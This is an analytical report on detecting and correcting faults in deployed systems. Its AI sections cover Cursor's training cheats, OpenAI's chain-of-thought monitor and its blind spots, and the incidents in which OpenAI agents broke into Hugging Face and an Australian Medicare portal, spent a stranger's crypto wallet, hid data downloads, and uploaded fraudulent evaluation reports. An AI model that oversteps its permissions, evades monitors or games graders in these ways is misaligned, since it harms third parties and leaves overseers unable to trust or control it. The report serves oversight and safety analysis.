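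Cursor has since found a more precise way to correct local mistakes. In a session with hundreds of tool calls, one bad call barely affects the final reward, so training does little to correct it. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how Cursor now inserts a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and then trains the model to respond the same way without the hint. A person or monitoring program still has to decide what counts as a mistake. While training Composer 2.5 in simulation, Cursor used AI monitoring tools to find new cheats, including one where the model recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file.

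### Harms that take longer than five hours

Composer usually gets a user's reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. A security hole may not cause trouble for months, and messy code may not slow anyone down until someone has to change it next year. The reward can't include these consequences because the five-hour retraining cycle ends long before they appear.

Training on outcomes discovered later would conflict with the need for on-policy data, which comes from the model being trained. If a bug comes to light three weeks after an edit, Cursor may have released 100 checkpoints, and the edit is evidence about a model that has since been replaced. Training directly on it would bring back the off-policy problems that the short cycle was meant to avoid.

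Evidence that takes a long time to arrive would be more useful for checking the reward. Every month, Cursor's staff could randomly sample older edits and check which later needed repair. If edits with high rewards needed repair as often as the others, the reward would not be measuring code quality. Cursor could also keep a small group of users on an older checkpoint for a month to see whether newer ones cause more trouble over time. Neither check would have to delay the five-hour updates, but staff would need the authority to stop the updates if the results were bad.

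The five-hour cycle may get longer. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks in the background and hear from the user only every few hours or less often. Feedback would be rarer, but it should reflect quality better because it would concern a finished piece of work. Cassano likewise says that Cursor was shortening the cycle while it worked out how to keep training stable, and will have to lengthen it again as tasks get longer.

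It is unclear whether Cursor still retrains a model every five hours. Its announcements of Composer 2.5 and Grok 4.5 don't mention the cycle, though the company trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including developers' interactions with its agents. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed its editor Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

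## AI agents whose actions were found hours to months later

Cursor's staff can't read all of Composer's sessions, and OpenAI has the same problem with the coding agents that its own employees use. An agent is a model that can run commands, change files and take many steps by itself to finish a task, so one session can leave a much longer record than a chat. As of March 2026, OpenAI had another model read the sessions first, and people looked only at what that model flagged (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*).

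### A review within 30 minutes

When an internal coding session at OpenAI ends, a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews the whole record. This includes the messages, the agent's commands and their results, and the agent's chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Within 30 minutes of the session's end, the monitor categorises any suspicious behaviour, rates its severity and alerts the teams that investigate it. The monitor covered more than 99.9% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, and most of the remainder came from custom or local set-ups.

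Over five months the monitor processed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the agents. If there were 20 million sessions, that is one in 20,000. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. With only about seven moderate alerts a day, people can investigate each one. Nobody has to read the other sessions, which protects employees' privacy.

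The review is asynchronous, and the half hour starts only when the session ends. If an agent breaks a rule five minutes into a four-hour session, the alert may come almost four and a half hours later. OpenAI hopes a faster monitor could eventually check actions before agents take them.

The reviews have led to at least one correction. An agent that had been denied access to something kept looking for ways around the restriction. OpenAI found that the wording of its own developer prompt had encouraged this, and revised the prompt. Similar incidents then became less common but didn't stop.

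### What the monitor might miss

OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged every incident that employees reported independently, as well as some that nobody had reported. This is weak evidence about missed cases because employees mostly report what is easy to notice. Suppose agents misbehave in 100 sessions, openly in ten and deep inside a long record in the other 90. Employees report the ten obvious cases, and the monitor catches those ten and 30 of the others. The monitor has then flagged every case the employees reported and found four times as many as they did, but it has missed 60.

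A formula that ecologists use to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping shows what goes wrong:

estimated total = monitor's cases × employees' cases ÷ cases on both lists

Here the estimate is 40 × 10 ÷ 10 = 40, so the monitor appears to have found everything. The formula works only if cases on one list are no more likely than others to be on the second. Obvious cases are more likely to be on both, so the estimate is too low.

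Ten reports would also be too few. Even if they were a random sample, the monitor could still be missing 26% of incidents, by the same calculation as for the ten clean chats in the statistics course.

OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet measure with confidence how much the monitor misses in real traffic. Planting known cases would help, as it would with the university tutors. In one such test, where an agent tries to sabotage code changes, the monitor performed perfectly, but OpenAI says the test is easier than real use in several ways. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may also miss the agent's violations, because a model that doesn't recognise an action as forbidden while doing the work may not recognise it when reading the log.

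### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test inside OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on that test. OpenAI had also left off many of the safeguards it uses for customers, to measure what the models could do without them. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

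OpenAI gives these dates in its technical report, including several warnings from before the intrusion:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents using the internet when they weren't allowed to |
| 27 June | After a security alert, staff traced the activity to a run of the same test and advised that the run didn't have to stop |
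| 4–5 July | The agents' activity made an internal service crash, and OpenAI took it offline and revoked their credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents with the intrusion and told Hugging Face |
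| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |

Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had also gone to the police without knowing who was responsible. The agents had taken tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, and Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). At ten seconds per event, a person would need about 47 hours to review them.

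The alert on 19 July concerned activity in OpenAI's own systems, and nothing in it pointed to Hugging Face. OpenAI's investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of those credentials in its own response to the incident. The two companies compared their findings and, in less than a day, established that they were probably investigating the same incident.

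OpenAI made the connection nine days after the intrusion began, but about eight weeks after its staff first saw agents misusing the message board and the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. Responders to an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, understood which test was causing the trouble and let it continue. OpenAI intervened on 5 July, but the leaders handling the incident didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. They treated the problem as a security fault in one service, fixed the weaknesses they had found and restarted the tests, and agents were back on the internet within a day.

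OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI had by then used the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the incident is not an independent test of them. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had responded differently from how they did on 27 June.

OpenAI arranged for two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the models' behaviour. Fortune (2026) reports that they published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report.

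### The Medicare portal

An earlier incident did less damage but took much longer to discover. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing old training and evaluation runs, so this wasn't a customer's use of a released product.

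In November the Australian government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct who knew what and when. The dates below are in Australian time, and the last one comes from SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

| Step | Date in 2026 | Time since the previous step |
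|---|---|---|
| The agent broke into the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | At least 29 days |
| The agency's cybersecurity team saw the email | 11 September | About 36 hours |
| The team confirmed that the weakness existed | 15 September | 4 days |
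| SBS News reported Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's announcement | 24 September | 9 days |

The first delay arose because OpenAI seems not to have noticed the intrusion until it searched its records after the Hugging Face incident. The second is harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew for at least four weeks that its agent had broken into a government system before it emailed an address that Services Australia provides for tip-offs from the public. The agency checked this mailbox once a day, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia. Altman had met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, but the incident didn't come up. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary committee that OpenAI should have informed those affected much sooner.

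The agency also took time to pass the news on, and the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity bodies heard nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Even if the agency had read the email and told them on the day it arrived, they would still have heard 83 days after the intrusion.

Services Australia neither provided nor deployed the agent, and it had no access to the record of what the agent had done or why. But only Services Australia could fix the weakness in its portal. Even if OpenAI had retrained the agent perfectly in July, anyone else who found the weakness could still have used it.

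In its email, OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records or personal information. Albanese also said that, at that stage, nobody was believed to have accessed personal information. In November the government accepted a review's recommendation to make AI companies report such incidents immediately, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Until that becomes law, the companies decide for themselves whether to do so.

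### Searching the old records

The Medicare intrusion was one of many that OpenAI found when it reviewed its logs. Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that the company was analysing about 50 petabytes of data and expected the work to take months. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Some notifications were for incidents other than break-ins. OpenAI says that in some cases the models had used internet access in unintended ways or had lacked restrictions that it now thinks they should have had. It considers the Hugging Face intrusion the most severe incident it has found.

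By mid-October, OpenAI's public list contained 19 incidents. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026) reports that most had happened in May or June and that OpenAI identified or published them months later. The company added four that week, all from June, and rated two critical. It found three of the four only in August or September.

In one of the four incidents, on 26 June, a model came across a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet and used it to buy something it needed for its task. OpenAI identified this in September. In one of the critical incidents, a model that was supposed to look up public information downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data and didn't tell its evaluators. In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Forlini (2026) also emphasises that the critical incidents took months to emerge.

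In the other critical incident, an internal model took 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website after the site had refused its request. Another AI model, which was grading the task, marked some of the answers right and some wrong, but did not consistently report that the internal model had taken the data without permission. If a grader misses a violation in training, the model may be rewarded for it and become more likely to do it again. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has suggested that such rewards may have contributed to the Hugging Face intrusion.

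OpenAI's findings fit this explanation. It searched the training records of the research model behind most of the intrusion and found that complex attempts to cheat had become more common during one training run, and that training had reinforced them. Unauthorised communication between agents had also increased. Training can therefore make a fault worse if nobody notices it, whereas an ordinary test doesn't change the model's weights.

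Outsiders found some incidents before OpenAI published them. A group of researchers documented more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents reportedly made to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, starting in mid-May. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* relays a Reuters report that the company had known about the edits for weeks. OpenAI said it hadn't published the incident because it resembled ones it had already described. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE, the company said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what a model's developers intend, "largely as a research question". Under that approach, it was natural to report incidents in research publications, which could wait, but a forum whose pages were being overwritten needed to know immediately.

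Another group of outside researchers found attacks that OpenAI had not disclosed, on targets including Australian government sites and the University of New Mexico. The researchers also suggested that OpenAI's agents may have attacked a cryptocurrency exchange in September (Nolan, 2026, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*). If so, agents were still escaping after the company's first round of corrections.

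Anthropic was affected as well as OpenAI. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The earliest incident therefore became public at least three months after it happened.

METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, includes 24 incidents from public documents, most of which METR believes occurred in real use rather than in training or testing. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of them and an OpenAI blog post supplied three. These counts don't measure whose agents misbehave more, because a company that publishes more of its incidents will have more in the catalogue. METR also notes that the public accounts often contain too little detail to judge how serious an incident was.

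### Stopping the agents

OpenAI's first corrections after the Hugging Face intrusion stopped its models from acting but did not change how they behaved. It began stopping the test on 19 July and blocked it completely the next day. By 23 July it reported having shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family, which it had missed because so little traffic went to it. OpenAI had the authority to switch everything off, but it needed ten days from the alert to find every copy.

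OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for the latest models it planned to release. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that the pause had lasted two weeks, that the largest planned training runs were still on hold, and that smaller training runs and tests were continuing. The company used the time to strengthen the security of its research systems and moved staff to safety work. Anthropic also paused some of its training, as Kahn (2026) reported on 1 September.

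A pause prevents the models in training from causing new incidents while staff make corrections, but it does not itself remove the cause.

OpenAI paused training in September after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This was its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environment and fixed the weaknesses they found. Training and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company announced the restart three weeks later, on 23 October.

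OpenAI says the exercise found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. But earlier in the year, a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations hadn't verified the fixes.

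The last incident on OpenAI's October list happened on 6 October, five days after training resumed. A model that was supposed to automatically check results tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. OpenAI found and published this within about two weeks, much faster than it did the incidents from June. Monitoring may have improved, but a list published in mid-October can't include an October incident that takes three months to find. The average delay for recent incidents will look short until the ones that take longer to find are discovered.

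### Faster alerts and a different default

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For its most capable models, those in the class of GPT-6 Astra, the requirement covers all tool use. The Hugging Face test, which ran unmonitored, would now be monitored under these rules.

For the most severe alerts, the company now also expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The 30-minute limit in the March system applied to the monitor's review of a finished session.

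Baum and Laux's distinction between acting by default and waiting for approval helps explain why the new rule could matter. On 27 June the test continued because nobody decided to stop it. Under the new rule, it would have had to stop unless someone could show that nothing was wrong, and the responders already knew of a problem. But it isn't clear whether OpenAI would have put that alert in the most severe group.

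A group of agents can also do a lot in half an hour. If the agents at Hugging Face took 30,000 actions in 48 hours, they averaged more than 300 every half hour. OpenAI aims for the monitoring system to eventually shut down severe cases without waiting for a person.

### Changing the tasks and the training

Changing the agents' tasks could prevent some of their behaviour, because an agent with an impossible task, plenty of computing time and no acceptable way to give up has little left to try except cheating. The Hugging Face agents were taking a test with 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved (93 ÷ 198, divided by 7 ÷ 700).

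Developers can remove tasks they know are impossible, or let agents report a task as impossible and stop. But developers can't always identify impossible tasks in advance. OpenAI traced some of the earliest trouble, in May, to a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on files the agent couldn't reach.

The system prompt and surrounding software also affect how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during these tasks. OpenAI built a test to measure this and found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal system prompt and software. This lowers the risk for ordinary users, but the tendency is still in the weights, so tests without these safeguards need strong isolation.

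Retraining is supposed to reduce the tendency itself. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward the model for stopping safely or asking for clarification when a task is broken. OpenAI is also training models to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority over them, and to stay within their permissions during long tasks.

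A simple calculation shows why graders have to do more than withhold the reward when they catch a model cheating. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 5% of the time and cheating produces the right answer 30% of the time. A correct answer scores 1, and anything else scores 0. If the grader catches a share *c* of the successful cheats and scores them 0, the expected reward for cheating is

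0.3 × (1 − *c*)

This is higher than the honest model's 0.05 unless the grader catches more than 83% of successful cheats. If the grader instead scores caught cheats at −1, the expected reward becomes 0.3 × (1 − 2*c*), and catching 42% gives honesty the higher expected reward.

On an impossible task, an honest attempt always scores 0. Without the penalty, cheating scores higher on average unless the grader catches every case, but with it, catching more than half is enough to make cheating score worse than an honest attempt. A small reward for correctly reporting that the task is impossible would lower that threshold further, though a model might then give up on tasks that are merely difficult, much as Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits.

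OpenAI said in August that it was already building many of its advances in alignment training into its next generation of models, but it gave no figures for how much they had changed the models' behaviour. It cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over lapses in honesty and in asking permission. These resembled several of the June incidents, which suggests that the problem had not been solved by then. Cancelling the release kept the model from users, but OpenAI would still have to retrain it to correct the fault.

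## Waymo's school bus violations before and after software fixes

In the autumn of 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, repeatedly filmed driverless Waymo cars passing buses that had stopped for children. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, updated its cars' software in November and filed a recall in December, but the cameras recorded more violations in December and January. A year later, the US road safety regulator was still investigating whether the fix was adequate.

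Waymo develops the driving software, owns the cars and runs the taxi service, so it is both provider and deployer. The school district couldn't see Waymo's logs or change its software, but it had its own systematic record of the failures, unlike most of the organisations that OpenAI's agents affected.

### Cameras on every bus

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus when its lights are flashing and its stop arm, a folding stop sign, is extended. The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) installed stop-arm cameras on all its buses in 2016, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* explains that the district mails each ticket to the car's registered owner, which for Waymo vehicles is the company itself.

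The cameras recorded a Waymo violation as early as the first week of term in August, but the bus drivers reported nothing. The district searched its footage for Waymo cars only after one drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), also learned of the Atlanta incident from the media. NHTSA opened its inquiry with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), in which it judged that earlier incidents were likely, partly because the cars were covering about two million miles a week.

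The cameras were a good check on Waymo because they recorded the same way before and after each software update, and the company didn't control what they counted. However, they covered only one district's buses, and investigators needed Waymo's logs to find out why a car hadn't stopped.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2025, first week of term | Austin's cameras recorded a Waymo violation |
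| 20 August | Waymo issued the software release it later blamed, which most cars received in mid-September |
| 22 September | A Waymo car drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta |
| 17 October | NHTSA opened an inquiry |
| 30 October | Waymo decided to release a fix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installed the fix on all affected cars |
| 20 November | Austin ISD, which had counted 19 violations, demanded that Waymo stop driving during bus hours |
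| 1 December | Austin's cameras recorded another violation |
| 10 December | Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Waymo cars passed two more Austin buses |
| 23 January | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency, opened an investigation |
| 6 November | NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked |

### The fix and the recall

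Waymo explains the fault in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA. Its cars have features that keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do, so it sometimes treated a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as an obstruction and moved it on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

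On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause and wrote a software change. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to release the change outside the normal schedule. After validating it, Waymo rolled it out in stages over 12 days. Based on these dates, the correction lag was 56 days, 38 of them before the decision to release.

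Waymo doesn't describe the validation in its recall report. In general, a driving system's developer can replay a logged scene in simulation with the new software, then vary it, for instance by moving the bus or adding a child. If the car now stays stopped, the developer can try the software on the road and release it to more cars in stages. Simulation can miss a failure that depends on something the developer didn't think to vary.

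The recall report also doesn't say whether the fix changed any weights. Waymo may have retrained a neural network, since the fault involved predictions, which driving systems often make with such networks. But Waymo says the software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying still for a school bus, and programmers might have achieved that with a new rule. If so, the software could still wrongly classify the car it is driving as an obstruction and move it in situations the rule doesn't cover.

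NHTSA emailed Waymo on 24 November to ask whether it had a fix and planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to issue a recall, more than two weeks after the last car had received the update. The cars didn't have to go to a workshop, and Waymo owned them all, so it had no customers to notify. In practice, the recall mainly put Waymo's account of the cause and the remedy on public record, where others could compare it with later violations. After NHTSA opened its query in November 2026, Waymo said it favoured further talks about recall procedures for self-driving software that changes over time, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*.

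### Violations the diagnosis didn't explain

Some of the violations don't fit Waymo's explanation. Most cars received the August release in mid-September, and Waymo says the first known event caused by this fault was on 22 September. But Austin's cameras had already recorded a violation in August. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools counted nine violations from May 2025 to late January, a period that began before the release.

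Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November. Even if all 12 came from Austin, seven of the district's first 19 violations remain unexplained. Waymo may have had another explanation for those seven, but it doesn't give one in the recall report.

Austin ISD complained in its letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that five violations had happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student was still in the road. But all 19 violations in the letter seem to have happened by 14 November, and the rollout finished on the 17th, so some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software. The five violations show that Waymo reassured the district too early, but they are weak evidence about whether the fix worked.

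The violation on 1 December is better evidence because every affected car had the update by then. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* reports that the district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, concluded that the changes "did not resolve the issue".

Human error contributed to the violation on 12 January. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a question to remote assistance, staff who advise the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

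Here the car did stop, and a person gave advice before it moved again, but the advice was wrong. Better predictions of other road users' behavior might not have prevented this. Waymo might have needed to show its agents a clearer picture, train them differently or require a second opinion before a car passes anything that might be a school bus.

### Reporting, analysis and corrective action

Reliability engineers handle repeat failures with a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system, or FRACAS. They record each failure, look for its cause, make a correction and check whether the failure returns. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) extend the practice to AI, where a repair can mean retraining a model, revising a policy or tightening a limit on what the system may do. They recommend retesting whatever a change affects.

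A repeat failure is a reason to recheck the diagnosis. When a Waymo car passes a school bus after the fix, the car may have missed the update, the fix may not work in that scene, or the engineers may have misunderstood the original fault. The violation may also have a different cause, as on 12 January. If engineers record all of these only as "passed a school bus", they can't tell which correction to make.

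In a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the software version and cause of each incident, whether remote assistance was involved, and how Waymo had first learned of it. From the last item, NHTSA could see how many violations Waymo had found through its own monitoring and how many it had learned of only from others' reports.

NHTSA also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Pan and colleagues warn that AI incident reports rarely include such usage figures, which are needed to turn a count of failures into a rate.

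### Did the violation rate fall?

The most direct way to test the fix is to compare this rate before and after it:

violation rate = illegal passes ÷ encounters with stopped school buses

Violations per mile are a poorer measure, because a car can drive thousands of miles on freeways or during the summer holidays without meeting a school bus. A raw count doesn't account for the size of the fleet. If the fleet and its encounters with school buses both grow by half while the number of violations stays the same, the rate per encounter has fallen by a third. Waymo's fleet seems to have grown. According to EcoloAuto, the 2,895 vehicles in NHTSA's query of November 2026 were nearly three quarters of the fleet, so the total was close to 4,000. In October 2025, NHTSA had estimated that 2,000 vehicles had the fifth-generation system, though Waymo's recall two months later covered 3,067.

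The number of encounters is missing, so violations per school week are a rough substitute for violations per encounter. Austin recorded 19 violations in the twelve and a half weeks to 14 November, or about 1.5 a week. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports a total of at least two dozen by 23 January, although Blad gives 23. If the total was 24, Austin had recorded five more violations. Allowing about three weeks for holidays, roughly six and a half school weeks passed between the end of the rollout and 23 January, so the rate was about 0.8 violations a week.

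The rate therefore seems to have halved, but the numbers are small. If the fix had had no effect, there would still have been about a 12% chance of five or fewer of the 24 violations falling in the later period.

Violations would also have roughly halved if the fix had worked perfectly on the fault that Waymo identified but left other causes alone. Seven unexplained violations in twelve and a half weeks is 0.56 a week. At that rate, Austin would have recorded between three and four after the fix, not far from the actual five. An incomplete diagnosis could therefore produce the same record as a weak correction, though this doesn't prove that the fix worked.

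NHTSA, which has seen more of the evidence, said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA was comparing counts from periods of different lengths, so they don't show that the fix made no difference. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the agency marked the total as confidential.

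Suppose there were 100 incidents, 40 in the nine weeks from mid-September to 17 November and 60 afterwards. If the 60 were spread over the 51 weeks until NHTSA opened its query, the weekly rate fell from 4.4 to 1.2. If they all happened before March, the rate up to then fell only from 4.4 to 4.1. The first pattern would suggest that the fix solved most of the problem, and the second that it hardly worked.

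The second pattern is possible. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes a Waymo statement that the company has received no citations since March 2026. A lack of citations doesn't prove a lack of violations, since Waymo's first known event, in September 2025, led to no citation, and many school districts may not have cameras like Austin's. But the claim is informative if it is true, because at Austin's rate of 0.8 violations a week, the district would have expected about six in the eight school weeks of April and May. The chance of recording none would have been about 0.2%.

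If the cameras were still working and Waymo was still driving during school bus hours, its handling of school buses had probably improved by spring. The cause could have been a later software update or a change in remote assistance, so a clean record since March wouldn't show that the November fix was adequate. NHTSA's query covers whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The NTSB expected its investigation to take 12 to 14 months, which would put its final report in early 2027.

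### Whether to keep driving during the fix

In its November letter, Austin ISD demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3:00 to 7:00 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. This is a little over eight hours each school day, or about a quarter of the week. Waymo "respectfully declined", as Sneed put it in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). Atlanta's schools also asked Waymo not to offer rides when children were arriving or leaving, according to Blad.

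Waymo relied mainly on its overall safety record. The company claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). If that is right and people who can't get a Waymo take a human-driven car, a suspension could lead to more injuries than it prevents. Waymo also said that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It pointed out that none of the violations had caused a collision and that the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus.

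An average over all driving doesn't show how the cars behave near school buses, where they had a known fault. A comparison with human drivers around buses is more relevant, but the published counts aren't enough to settle it. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports a little over 7,000 illegal passes in the district, apparently per year. Over a 36-week school year, that is about 194 a week, compared with Waymo's 1.5 in the autumn. Waymo's cars were therefore doing better than the average driver only if they made up more than about 0.8% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus.

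The absence of collisions is also weak evidence of safety. Two dozen illegal passes without a collision are compatible with a risk of up to 12% per pass, by the calculation used for the tutors' clean chats. The true risk was probably far lower, since the cars can detect pedestrians, but the violations alone don't show that.

The district argued that a company shouldn't expose children to a known fault while trying out a fix, whether or not Waymo's cars were worse than human drivers overall. It asked for a suspension only during the hours when buses were running. If Waymo had agreed on 20 November, it would presumably have avoided most of the four or five violations that Austin recorded over the next two months, including one at 7:55 a.m. on 12 January.

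Waymo has accepted temporary limits on driving because of other faults. In the spring of 2026, it restricted driving in certain weather while it worked on a fix for cars that could enter flooded roads. NHTSA recorded this as an interim remedy. Later, after errors around construction zones, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could find and address the causes. It began updating the software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. Limiting driving during school bus hours would have been a similar stopgap, but it would have taken the cars off all streets at busy times of day, rather than off one kind of road.

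A full suspension had another drawback, because Waymo couldn't tell whether the bus fix worked if its cars stayed off the road while buses were running. Waymo could have dealt with this by putting human drivers in some of its cars during those hours. The drivers could brake if a car started to pass a bus, and Waymo could count each intervention as a failure. If these cars had encountered as many buses as Waymo's cars did in the autumn, two school weeks without a failure would have been fairly good evidence of improvement, since the chance of that at the old failure rate was about 5%. With fewer cars, the test would have taken longer.

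## A hospital sepsis model and pre-approved retraining of medical devices

American hospitals using the Epic Sepsis Model were in a similar position to Austin's school district, which could count Waymo's violations but couldn't change the software. The model estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records software to many hospitals, released it in 2018 and kept its details proprietary. Hospitals could see which patients became ill, but only Epic could change how the model calculated their risk. Epic has since replaced this version, though many hospitals were still using it in 2025.

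### The test at Michigan

Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before independent researchers properly evaluated it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had scored each patient every 15 minutes, and the researchers compared these scores with later evidence of sepsis, which occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations (7%).

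At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18%. It detected 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of the flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis.

The researchers also measured discrimination, or how well the scores separated patients with sepsis from the rest. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

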